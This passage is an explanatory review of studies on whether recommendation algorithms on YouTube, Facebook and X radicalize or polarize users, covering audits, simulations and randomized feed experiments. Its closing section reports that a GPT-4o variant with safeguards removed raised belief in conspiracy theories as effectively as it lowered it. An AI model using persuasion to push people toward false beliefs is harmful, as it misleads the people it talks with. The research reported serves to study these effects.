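4. The person doesn't subscribe to any channel of that category, which leaves 3.0%.

If only moves to extremist channels count, the figure is 1.0% of participants and 0.002% of all visits to videos.

The supplement to the paper describes three of these events. One participant watched a WIRED video about the races of Middle-earth and then followed a recommendation to a video from Survive the Jive, a channel on the extremist list, about the ancient history of Ireland. Another searched for the conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza and then went to a video from PragerU, which is on the same list. The third went from English Heritage to a "Stop the Steal" video and then to one claiming outstanding evidence of fraud in the 2020 election.

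These cases show that the definition is lenient in one way. A single click that could be a step on a radicalization pathway is enough to meet it, whatever the particular video contains and whatever the person does next.

The definition is strict in one respect, because its last two conditions exclude people who already subscribe. Chen and colleagues sensibly leave them out because a subscriber has asked for the content. But the rule would also exclude anyone who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. The researchers call their figures a lower bound, partly because the extension missed everything people watched on their phones.

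### Real accounts, with and without free choice

Browsing records reflect both what YouTube offers and what people pick. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, separated the two with an audit. In the fall of 2020, they recruited 1,639 US users, who logged into their own YouTube accounts and installed a plug-in that recorded their recommendations. Each user started from one of 24 videos, assigned at random. Some then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most. Others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one, and so were in effect sock puppets with real people's histories.

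Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when people chose for themselves, but not under the fixed rules. This suggests that the users' choices produced the difference.

In both groups, the video that was playing strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations, which Brown and colleagues call a rabbit hole. The influence of earlier videos faded quickly, and only the last two mattered much. The researchers use "radicalization pathway" only for recommendations that become both narrower and more extreme. Recommendations narrowed as people continued, but on average the researchers found no such pathway. Recommendations drifted toward moderately conservative videos for everyone, including Democrats. According to The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), the researchers suggest this may be because YouTube has more conservative videos,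 or because those videos attract more views, watch time or likes.

The experiment covers a single sitting and a convenience sample, so it can't rule out a slower drift. The team also looked for individual users who departed from the average in an earlier analysis, described for a general audience in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*. In that analysis, 527 users followed fixed rules for 20 steps, and 14 of them, or about 3%, ended up in what the researchers then called rabbit holes.

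It is tempting to treat this as confirmation of the 3.0% that Chen and colleagues found, but the two figures have little in common:

| | Chen and colleagues | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the videos | The user | A fixed rule |
| Period | About four months | 20 clicks |
| What counts | Following one recommendation to a more extreme category, without subscribing to that category | Ending up with recommendations that are both extreme and narrow |
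| How they define "extreme" | Lists of channels | More liberal or conservative than 95% of all recommendations |

The Brookings cutoff is hard to interpret because it is relative. Some recommendations will always be more extreme than 95% of the rest, even on a site with no extremist content. The requirement for narrowness is also fairly loose, since it allows a variance of up to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2, or a standard deviation of about 0.63. The 14 users are a reason to look at individuals as well as averages, but they don't show that 3% of people end up among extremists.

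Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) reported in their working paper that liberals and conservatives got slightly different recommendations even under fixed rules. The difference does not appear in the 2026 version, which has more participants and a comparison by party, so the effect is probably very small.

### Did the audience already exist?

If recommendations don't explain most far-right viewing, something else must. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, propose an account based on supply and demand. On the supply side, YouTube made political video extremely cheap. One person with a webcam can produce an hour of video in an hour, without working up through a television network, and can live on donations from a small but devoted audience. (The most successful do much better than that. Jordan Peterson was making upwards of $33,000 a month from one crowdfunding site before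 leaving it.)

On the demand side, Munger and Phillips point to people, many of them men, who have lost jobs or social ties and have a lot of free time. Some already held views further to the right than anything on television, and they started watching when channels that suited them appeared. In this account, the recommender makes such channels easier to find, but it matches people with content they already want.

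Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into conservatives, the alt-lite and the alt-right. Their main evidence is that views of the alt-lite and alt-right channels dropped steeply from the middle of 2017, about a year and a half before YouTube's changes of January 2019, even though these channels were uploading more videos. Conservative channels kept growing or held steady. They suggest, as a hypothesis that fits these trends, that many viewers had settled for the far right when it was "the only game in town" and left once mainstream conservatives like Ben Shapiro arrived.

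Horta Ribeiro (2019), who led the 2019 audit, replied to an early draft in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*. He agreed that the popular theory was too simple, but pointed out that YouTube had banned the alt-right channels that ranked first, third and fifth by views. Their audience might have followed them to other sites such as BitChute instead of losing interest. He also argued that a hidden audience can't explain the commenters who moved from milder channels to the alt-right over several years, which looked to him more like recruitment.

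The Nielsen data help with the first objection, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the categories of deleted videos. With those videos included, the far-right community still peaked early and then shrank, as Munger and Phillips would expect. But the decline was slight, and time spent on far-right videos increased. The far-right audience seems to have stopped growing before 2019, though the evidence that it collapsed is much weaker.

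The second objection is harder to settle. A person who moves from watching Joe Rogan to watching white nationalists over two years may have wanted that content all along or may have learned to want it, and their viewing history would look the same either way.

### Were susceptible people radicalized before 2019?

Chen and colleagues raise the main objection to their own findings, which is that the people most open to extremist videos may have first seen them before YouTube changed its recommender. By 2020 these people would already have subscribed to the channels, so the study would class them as a willing audience. Even the 2018 survey may have come too late, since years of recommendations could already have influenced respondents' answers. The same objection applies to Brown and colleagues, whose participants used the system of late 2020. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation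 systems has limited polarization effects* similarly notes that finding many subscribers among the viewers doesn't rule out that recommendations introduced them to the content.

Three of the four years in the Nielsen data, however, came before the January 2019 announcement. The far-right community did not grow in 2017 and 2018, and far-right videos were not more common late in long sessions. Both should have happened if the old recommender had been converting moderates in large numbers. The fall in views of far-right videos that Munger and Phillips found also began under the old system.

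New people also reach adulthood and start watching political videos every year, so low rates in 2020 are unlikely to mean only that the old recommender had already converted everyone susceptible. They could still mean that YouTube's changes had worked, in which case they are weak evidence about the period before those changes.

The researchers with data from before 2019 couldn't see what was recommended, and those who could didn't start until 2020. The older data make mass conversion unlikely, but they are compatible with a recommender that introduced a few viewers in every thousand to channels they would otherwise never have found. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their analysis reveals little about individuals or small groups.

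### What happened to people's beliefs

The studies so far measure viewing, or attitudes at only one time. For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) surveyed the attitudes of 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and collected records of what the participants watched on YouTube in between.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant two of five issues: race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. For each issue, people rated four statements on a seven-point scale. One of the abortion statements was about continuing to support an organization that shares their beliefs on abortion even if it sometimes resorts to violence. The person's score is the average of the four ratings, and it measures willingness to back illegal or violent action for a cause, whichever side the person is on. Someone can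 therefore become more extreme by this measure without changing their mind about abortion.

Chandio and Nithyanand calculated how much each person's score had changed on each of the two issues and kept the larger change. The mean change was +0.47 points, with a standard deviation of 0.98. They labeled people "more extreme" if their score rose by more than 1.45 points, which is one standard deviation above the mean. This applied to 158 people, or 14.4%.

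These numbers do not show that the average American moved half a point toward political violence in a year, or that one in seven radicalized.

The mean is mostly a product of keeping the larger of two changes. Suppose that nobody's attitudes change, but people answer a little differently each time, so that one score happens to go up by half a point and the other down by half a point. The rule records +0.5. In general, the larger of two changes *A* and *B* is (*A* + *B*)/2 + |*A* − *B*|/2. If there is no real change, the first part averages zero, but the second can never be negative. If both changes follow a normal curve around zero with standard deviation σ, and have a correlation of ρ, the average of the larger one is

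σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

With a correlation of 0.5, σ has to be about 1.07 to produce the reported standard deviation of 0.98. The formula then gives a mean of 0.43 from noise alone, which is nearly all of the 0.47. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 0.37.

The paper's appendix supports this reading. For individual issues, the average change ranged from 0.06 points for vaccines to 0.13 for abortion on a seven-point scale. These figures, about a tenth of a point per year, are the ones to use for the typical person. According to the paper, the changes cluster tightly around zero, and earlier research found that extremist attitudes were generally stable over a year.

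The 14.4% figure has a different problem because the label is relative to the mean. In a normal distribution, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the rule would label roughly one person in six even if all the changes were noise. It would also label about one in six if everyone had moved two points toward violence, because the mean would have moved with them.

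The threshold also doesn't take into account where people ended up. Scores are averages of four whole-number answers, so the smallest rise that qualifies is 1.5 points, or six points in total across the four statements. A person who went from 1 to 2.5 would get the label while still disagreeing with most of the statements. Some of the 158 may well have radicalized, but two surveys aren't enough to distinguish them from people who misread a question or were in a bad mood. Asking the same people again after a week or two would have shown how much the answers vary when beliefs have had little time to change.

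Only 623 of the 1,100 people had any recorded YouTube viewing, and the researchers excluded those with fewer than 50 recorded videos. That left 52 people labelled "more extreme", whom they compared with 286 whose scores had changed by about the average amount. The videos the 52 watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than those the 286 watched.

The paper marks these differences as statistically significant, but it also marks differences of 0.2% as significant. This is because the researchers drew videos from each group's viewing histories many thousands of times, then tested the draws as if each were a separate observation. Repeated drawing is useful for giving every person equal weight, but the group still has only 52 people.

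Chandio and Nithyanand also tried to find out whether creators lead their audiences or follow them. *The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024), a later version of the supply-and-demand account, focuses on audience measurement, because creators learn what people want from likes and view counts. In the "more extreme" group, Chandio and Nithyanand found that angry videos from the group's favorite channels predicted angrier viewing within three days, and that angrier viewing also predicted angrier videos. But these were two of 24 such tests, six of which gave significant results. For each test, the researchers reported the time lag with the strongest result, so some of the six findings are probably due to chance. They also acknowledge that one change can predict another without causing it.

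The timing within the year doesn't fit a simple pathway either. The people labeled "more extreme" watched less angry and aggrieved content at the end of the year than at the beginning, while the comparison group's videos became angrier.

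## Why automated accounts and real users give different answers

In some audits, automated accounts that accept whatever YouTube recommends get somewhat more extreme videos as they go on, but real people mostly reach extreme videos by other routes. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, call this the amplification paradox, because if the recommender favors extreme content, we would expect recommendations to drive most of the viewing.

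The contrast between automated accounts and real users is milder than it sounds. Haroon and colleagues' automated accounts got few recommendations for problematic channels, and the Nielsen data don't rule out that recommendations account for a good share of views of far-right videos. The proposed explanation for the remaining difference is that automated accounts click on things that people would skip.

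### A model with 600 users and 600 items

The researchers built a small simulated platform to show how both findings could be true. It has 600 users, arranged from the most left-leaning to the most right-leaning, and 600 items: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 center, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each item has a value, or utility, to each user. Center items appeal to most users, while far-right items have much value only to users near the right-hand end. "Extreme" simply means niche here, since the model does not represent what the items say, and the researchers note that videos about Japanese carpentry might behave the same way.

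The recommender has no access to these values. It uses collaborative filtering, recommending what similar users have consumed. For each user, it finds the ten others with the most similar histories and scores each item by how many of them have consumed it, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose it used only three similar users, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third had watched a certain video. The video's score would be (0.5 + 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.7.

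The researchers first let every user interact with the recommender about 60 times, to give it data. Then they repeatedly picked a user, erased that user's history, put a single item in its place and watched what happened over the next 20 steps. At each step, the recommender offered 20 new items and the user chose one, by one of two rules:

- **Random choice.** The user is equally likely to pick any of the 20 items. This imitates an audit account that follows recommendations blindly.
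- **Choice by preference.** The chance of picking an item is proportional to its value to the user.

### What counts as amplification

Whether a recommender amplifies a topic depends on how much of it the user would consume otherwise. The researchers use as their baseline the share the topic would have if the user chose from the whole catalog, again with chances proportional to value. They call this the topic's relative utility. A topic is amplified if the user consumes more than this share, and deamplified if the user consumes less.

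For example, suppose a catalog has eight mainstream videos worth 6 points each to a particular user and two far-right videos worth 1 point each. The far-right videos contribute 2 of the 50 total points, so the baseline is 4%.

Now suppose the recommender offers this user three of the mainstream videos and both far-right ones. An auditor would record that 40% of the recommendations were far-right, and an account that clicked at random would watch far-right videos 40% of the time. The user, who chooses by preference, would watch them 10% of the time (2 points out of 20). This is still amplification, because it exceeds 4%. So a user's dislike of extreme videos isn't enough to produce deamplification unless the recommender also offers few of them.

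### The same recommender with different clicks

Users who chose at random got more far-left and far-right recommendations as they went on, wherever they had started. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalog, so the recommender began by offering about as many as random selection would. At an average of 15%, a user choosing at random would watch three far-right items in 20 steps instead of two and a half. This effect is very small, although it is in the same direction that some audits found.

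The drift probably happens because niche items have small audiences with similar tastes. A random click on a far-right item makes the user resemble the few people who consume such items, so the recommender offers more of what those people chose. A click on a center item provides much less information about the user's tastes.

When users chose by preference, those who started in the center rarely got or chose extreme items. Those who started on the far right did not get or choose far-right items much more often than the random choosers had. Users never consumed extreme items more often than the baseline, wherever they started.

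The users who most prefer far-right items apparently consumed many fewer of them than they wanted. A rough calculation from the published parameters suggests that these users, about one in 12, would choose far-right items a little over 40% of the time if they picked from the whole catalog. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that people with unmet demand turn to subscriptions and other websites, which fits the panel data.

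The researchers tried only one set of parameters. They compare their model to an existence proof because it shows that a simple system *can* produce both findings, and they don't claim it is a realistic model of YouTube. The baseline is also questionable, because nobody knows YouTube's whole catalog, and without recommendations people would rely on search, friends and links, which have their own biases. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* objects to the idea of a neutral baseline, because the usual choices depend on parts of the system that past amplification has already influenced.

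### Bots that replay a real person's history

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) makes a related comparison on YouTube itself. Ideally, the team would have compared what people watch with what they would watch without recommendations, but only the platform could arrange that. Hosseinmardi told Analytics at Wharton (2024) that the team instead examined what people's experience would look like if they had no preferences of their own.

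The researchers took histories of 120 videos each from a Nielsen panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history they used four bots, all logged into Google accounts. The four watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them, and then split up:

| Bot | What it watched next |
|---|---|
| Control | The 60 videos that the person really watched |
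| Up next | The top recommendation in the sidebar, every time |
| Random sidebar | A random pick from the top 30 in the sidebar |
| Random homepage | A random pick from the top 15 on the homepage |

The last three are the "counterfactual bots". If they end up with more partisan videos than the control, the recommender is pushing people toward partisan content. If they end up with less partisan videos, the person's own choices contribute more to partisan viewing than the recommender does.

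The main experiment used 125 histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who had watched varying amounts of far-right video. The second group was heavily overrepresented, since such people account for only about 1% of the histories in the larger sample. The researchers scored each channel's partisanship on a scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and labeled a video far-right if its channel was more than two standard deviations to the right of the average. A channel could therefore count as far-right because it was unusually partisan compared with other channels, even if it didn't promote a white ethnostate.

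For the centrists, all four bots watched mostly nonpartisan videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) reported in an earlier version of the paper that the differences between the bots were small, with an effect size below 0.2. For the far-right viewers, the counterfactual bots watched videos that were less partisan than the control's, and the gap was widest for the 17 histories with the most far-right viewing. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so 30 more would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09 points, or about one standard deviation. The gap stayed about the same over the next 60 videos. The researchers found similar results for far-left viewers, and also when the bots for the 17 far-right histories subscribed to the three channels each person visited most.

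They conclude that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". This result is easy to get for heavy viewers, because someone who watches little besides far-right videos could hardly get recommendations more partisan than what they already choose. The popular claim is mainly about moderates, and 32 centrist histories are enough to rule out a large average effect but not a rare one. If one centrist history in 100 led to far-right recommendations, a random sample of 32 would include no such history about 72% of the time.

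Attributing the gap to preferences alone is also a problem. Suppose the sidebar always contains one far-right video and 29 harmless ones, and a certain person always clicks the far-right one. The random-sidebar bot would watch a far-right video about 3% of the time, while the control would watch only far-right videos. By the study's method, the whole difference would count as the person's preference. Yet without the sidebar, the person might never have found those videos. Recommendations can look moderate on average even if they reliably include the one video a susceptible user will choose.

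The earlier Nielsen study found that people watched more far-right content after a binge, but it couldn't determine why. The experiment helps explain this by using bots to test whether YouTube overreacts to binges. When a person had watched three or four far-right videos among the last six of the shared history, the control went on to watch more partisan videos than the counterfactual bots did. So the extra viewing does not seem to come from a sudden increase in far-right recommendations. The researchers interpret a binge as a sign that the person's preferences have changed. That seems reasonable, but the study doesn't identify what changed them, and it could have been the videos themselves.

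### How long far-right recommendations last

In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's history. They measured the "forgetting time", the number of videos it took for the recommendations to look like those a centrist would get.

Sidebar recommendations became neutral about 30 videos after the switch. The average homepage recommendation did too, but a few far-right videos kept appearing until the experiment ended, 90 videos after the switch. Other bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching. Their sidebars changed just as quickly, but their homepages took longer to adjust and were still somewhat more partisan after 90 videos. In *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Reissman and Gardiner report Hosseinmardi's explanation that the sidebar depends more on the video now playing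 and the homepage more on the viewer's preferences.

Thirty videos might take a heavy user a couple of days to watch, but they could take months for the median participant in Chen and colleagues' study, who watched about 12 minutes a week. The bots also changed what they watched completely and at once. Someone who was losing interest in far-right videos but still clicked on the occasional one would presumably keep seeing them recommended for longer.

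The researchers also caution that their data come from after YouTube's 2019 changes and cover only desktop computers, and that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They add that the partisan scores describe whole channels, so a mild video and an inflammatory one from the same host count as equally partisan.

### What fixed preferences leave out

The users in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' model never change what they value. By the same rough calculation as before, a user in the exact middle would pick a far-right item from the whole catalog about once in 10,000 choices, even after consuming every far-right item on the platform. The model can explain why moderates skip extreme items, but it can't test whether watching such items would radicalize them, because it rules out that change from the start. The researchers suggest that other models should include preferences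 that respond to recommendations.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on whether users' preferences change. In its model, the recommender never offers anything harmful, but users can reject its suggestions and find harmful material elsewhere. The researchers prove that if preferences are fixed, recommending the most appealing items both maximizes clicks and minimizes harm, because a user who accepts a recommendation doesn't look elsewhere that time. Adding a penalty for harm would therefore not change the policy.

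The result no longer holds once users' preferences move toward what they consume. Suppose users accept 80% of recommendations and 10% of what they find on their own is harmful. They then choose something harmful on their own 2% of the time. If more appealing recommendations raise acceptance to 90%, that figure falls to 1%. But if those recommendations also change users' tastes, so that 30% of what they find on their own is harmful, it rises to 3%. A test that holds users' tastes fixed would show an improvement to 1% instead.

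Models in which opinions change can have the opposite answer built in. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, describe an early one by Rossi and colleagues, in which a single user's opinion grew more extreme, which in turn increased engagement. But that recommender had only two articles to offer, one at each extreme of the topic, so the user's opinion could probably only have moved toward an extreme. In Davidson and Ye's own simulations, which include milder content, initially neutral populations were more prone to polarize, while already polarized ones did not get worse. These results depend on the rule for how opinions respond to videos, just as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' result for moderates depends on the rule that opinions don't respond at all.

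### A sock puppet is already a simulated user

The rule a sock puppet uses to choose what to click can mislead researchers, just as its fixed preferences can. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two choice rules with the same catalog, recommender and data. Changing the rule alone changed the conclusion about whether the recommender favors extreme content. An auditor who used only the random rule would have correctly recorded what the recommender offered but wrongly predicted what people would watch.

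An automated account that chooses recommendations at random picks far-right videos more often than most people would, but less often than someone who would pick the one far-right video from every list. Giving the account a typical user's preferences corrects the estimate for the average user, but still doesn't represent that person.

Some recent audits give their automated accounts more realistic rules. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated viewers of short videos on the recorded behavior of only two real people. For one person, training reduced the average error in predicted watch time from 6.7 to 5.1 seconds. For the other, the average error stayed at about 19 seconds, although it fell relative to the length of viewing.

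*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model decided whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, according to one of 14 personas based on census and political survey data. This addresses the problem of accounts that click on anything. But the researchers kept the personas fixed so that they could change an account's stated age, gender or location without changing how it behaved. An account with a moderate persona would therefore stay moderate, whatever X showed it.

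## Randomized experiments on feeds and conversations

A randomized experiment can show whether a feed changes people's minds, which automated accounts and panel studies cannot. Chance decides who gets which feed, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a reliable difference in their beliefs at the end must come from the feed.

These experiments mostly report an average effect, which is the mean answer in one group minus the mean answer in the other. Many give it in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

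### A copy of YouTube with adjustable recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) is the most direct test of the rabbit-hole claim. It reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. The researchers built a website that looks like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched one video, chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. They spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Across all four experiments, the researchers manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations and recorded 31,000 decisions to watch, like or save something.

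The recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers changed the mix. Some participants got a balanced set, with two videos from each side of the issue. Others got a slanted set, with three of the four videos taking the same side as the one they had just watched. Participants answered five or eight questions on the policy about a week before the session and again right after it. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), which is easier to read as a scale from 0 to 100.

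The researchers also divided participants into thirds by their earlier answers. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives watched by 12. People's opinions hardly moved, even though the experiments could reliably detect effects of 2 to 4 points. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 3 points more conservative than those who got balanced ones. Among moderates who started with a conservative video, the difference was 5 points.

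These exceptions shouldn't be dismissed as noise, because both remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests, and both are in the direction the rabbit-hole claim predicts. However, the second experiment, on the same topic but with participants from a different source, found neither effect.

The first video had a clearer influence than the recommendations. When the recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. So the questions could detect some persuasion within a single session.

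YouTube's own recommendations for these videos did not grow more extreme, and extreme videos led to slightly milder ones. The first three experiments therefore tested a narrow feed rather than an escalating one. To test escalation in the fourth, the researchers showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, but the escalating sequence had no detectable effect on their opinions.

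This is good evidence against the idea that half an hour of slanted or escalating videos moves the average viewer's opinions in the same direction. It is weaker evidence about extremism, because the researchers avoided subjects like white nationalism for ethical reasons, and holding an extreme opinion about the minimum wage is very different from wanting a white ethnostate. The recommendations also were not based on anyone's viewing history.

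The researchers respond to the complaint that 23 minutes is too short by noting that the median exposure in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds, and that even video messages of about a minute have changed attitudes. That is a fair reply to the claim that short exposure can't persuade, but it doesn't address effects that build up over months. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft covering the first three experiments, mentions that two of the experiments included another survey about a week after the session. The researchers did not analyze that survey because they had found so little right after the session, so any delayed effect would have gone unnoticed.

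### Months on real platforms

Other experiments changed the feeds that people used in daily life, for between ten days and six months.

Two of the experiments ran during the 2020 US election in cooperation with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. In the treatment group's feeds, they lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first.

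The experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) didn't need X's cooperation, because X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished. Since 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, the experiment could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm off and turning it on.

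The remaining two experiments used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without asking the platforms. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the extension intercepted posts in batches of 35 before they reached the user's X feed. A classifier picked out the political posts, and the extension moved those expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking favored posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and moved insults and outrage down. Another mixed in articles from 95 news organizations.

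Several of these studies measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and the measure is the gap between the two ratings.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected on eight measures; the data rule out 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction |
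| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned off | 7 weeks | 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) |
| *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* | Hostile political posts moved down | 10 days | Thermometer gap 2.1 points smaller |
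| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, pooled | 6 months | Polarization index 0.027 standard deviations lower; thermometer gap 1.5 points smaller |

### Does turning an algorithm off undo its effects?

The results from Meta's platforms and from X appear to conflict, and Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation. X's algorithm favored conservative posts and showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't remove them. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore find no effect on people's opinions even if the algorithm changed them before the experiment began.

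This objection also applies to the panel studies, and it weakens the Facebook results as evidence that the feed never mattered. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because adding more might have harmed people. They therefore tested whether a less partisan feed makes people less partisan within three months, not whether a partisan feed had made them partisan in the first place. The treatment was also weaker than it sounds, since political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw.

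The X experiment randomly assigned people's feeds during the study, but the people for whom the algorithm was turned on had previously chosen the chronological feed, which requires an active decision. They were older and better educated on average and used X more for news. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but one they didn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control, could still explain it.

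The Facebook and X results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Facebook data exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which only just rules out an effect as large as the one on X, and the two experiments measured different things. The X experiment also found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, takes the contrast to mean that effects vary by platform, population and moment. That is probably true as well, since platforms and elections differ, though the result of turning X's algorithm off matches the one from Meta.

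Among X users who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump completely unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The switched group also became more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. The opinions that changed were not extremist ones, and the feed seems to have strengthened views that people were already inclined to hold.

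The two experiments with browser extensions confirm that the content of a feed can change how people feel about the other party. Moving hostile posts up the feed increased polarization, and moving them down reduced it. Stray and colleagues report an effect of 1.5 points on the thermometer gap, which equals two and a half years of growth at the US rate of about 0.6 points a year. But this result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to radicalization.

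### When everyone's feed changes at once

An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds leaves the rest of the platform as it was. If a company changed the ranking for everyone, people would also react to what other users clicked, and creators would adjust what they post.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these effects with hundreds of people on a small news site they had built. Each participant saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one, and could then highlight it, similar to liking or sharing a post. Clicks and highlights moved an article up the list for later participants.

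In the researchers' model, a click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + *η*, where *η* is the reward for active engagement. At the highest setting, *η* is 100, so one person who clicks and highlights counts as much as 101 people who only click. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so they had disproportionate influence on the ranking. With full personalization, the left, center and right each get their own list, but the moderate right still shares one with the extreme right. The articles the most extreme users liked therefore rose to the top of the moderates' list, and moderates clicked on them more.

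Combining personalization with a reward for highlights led people to read more extreme articles than a ranking with neither. This is a rare experimental demonstration of a radicalization pathway in what people consume, and it required no change in their tastes. The researchers measured only clicks, so it is unknown whether people's beliefs also changed.

Clementson similarly argues that ranking by engagement changes the supply of posts over time, because people learn what kind of post does well. Stray and colleagues also expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone. The effects in the table may therefore underestimate what a platform does to a society. They are better estimates of what a feed does to one person when everything else stays the same, which is also what most tests with simulated users try to reproduce.

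### Conversations with AI

In experiments, chatbots have moved beliefs much further than recommenders, which can only choose among things people have made. A chatbot can write an argument for one reader and respond to that reader's objections.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in Science with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants explained the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds of messages, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory dropped by about 20% on average, or 16 points for someone who started at 80, and the drop was still there two months later.

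After discussing a theory they believed, about a quarter of people ended up below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now leaned against it. Few experiments publish a figure like this, and it shows that a substantial minority of people can change sides within minutes on something they believe.

These people moved away from a conspiracy theory, persuaded by mostly accurate facts. Costello and colleagues reported in January 2026 that conversations with a model can also move people toward one. In three experiments, about 2,700 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of the model without its usual safeguards increased belief as effectively as it reduced it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase. The participants had started out undecided, however, which makes them easier to move than people who firmly reject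 a theory.

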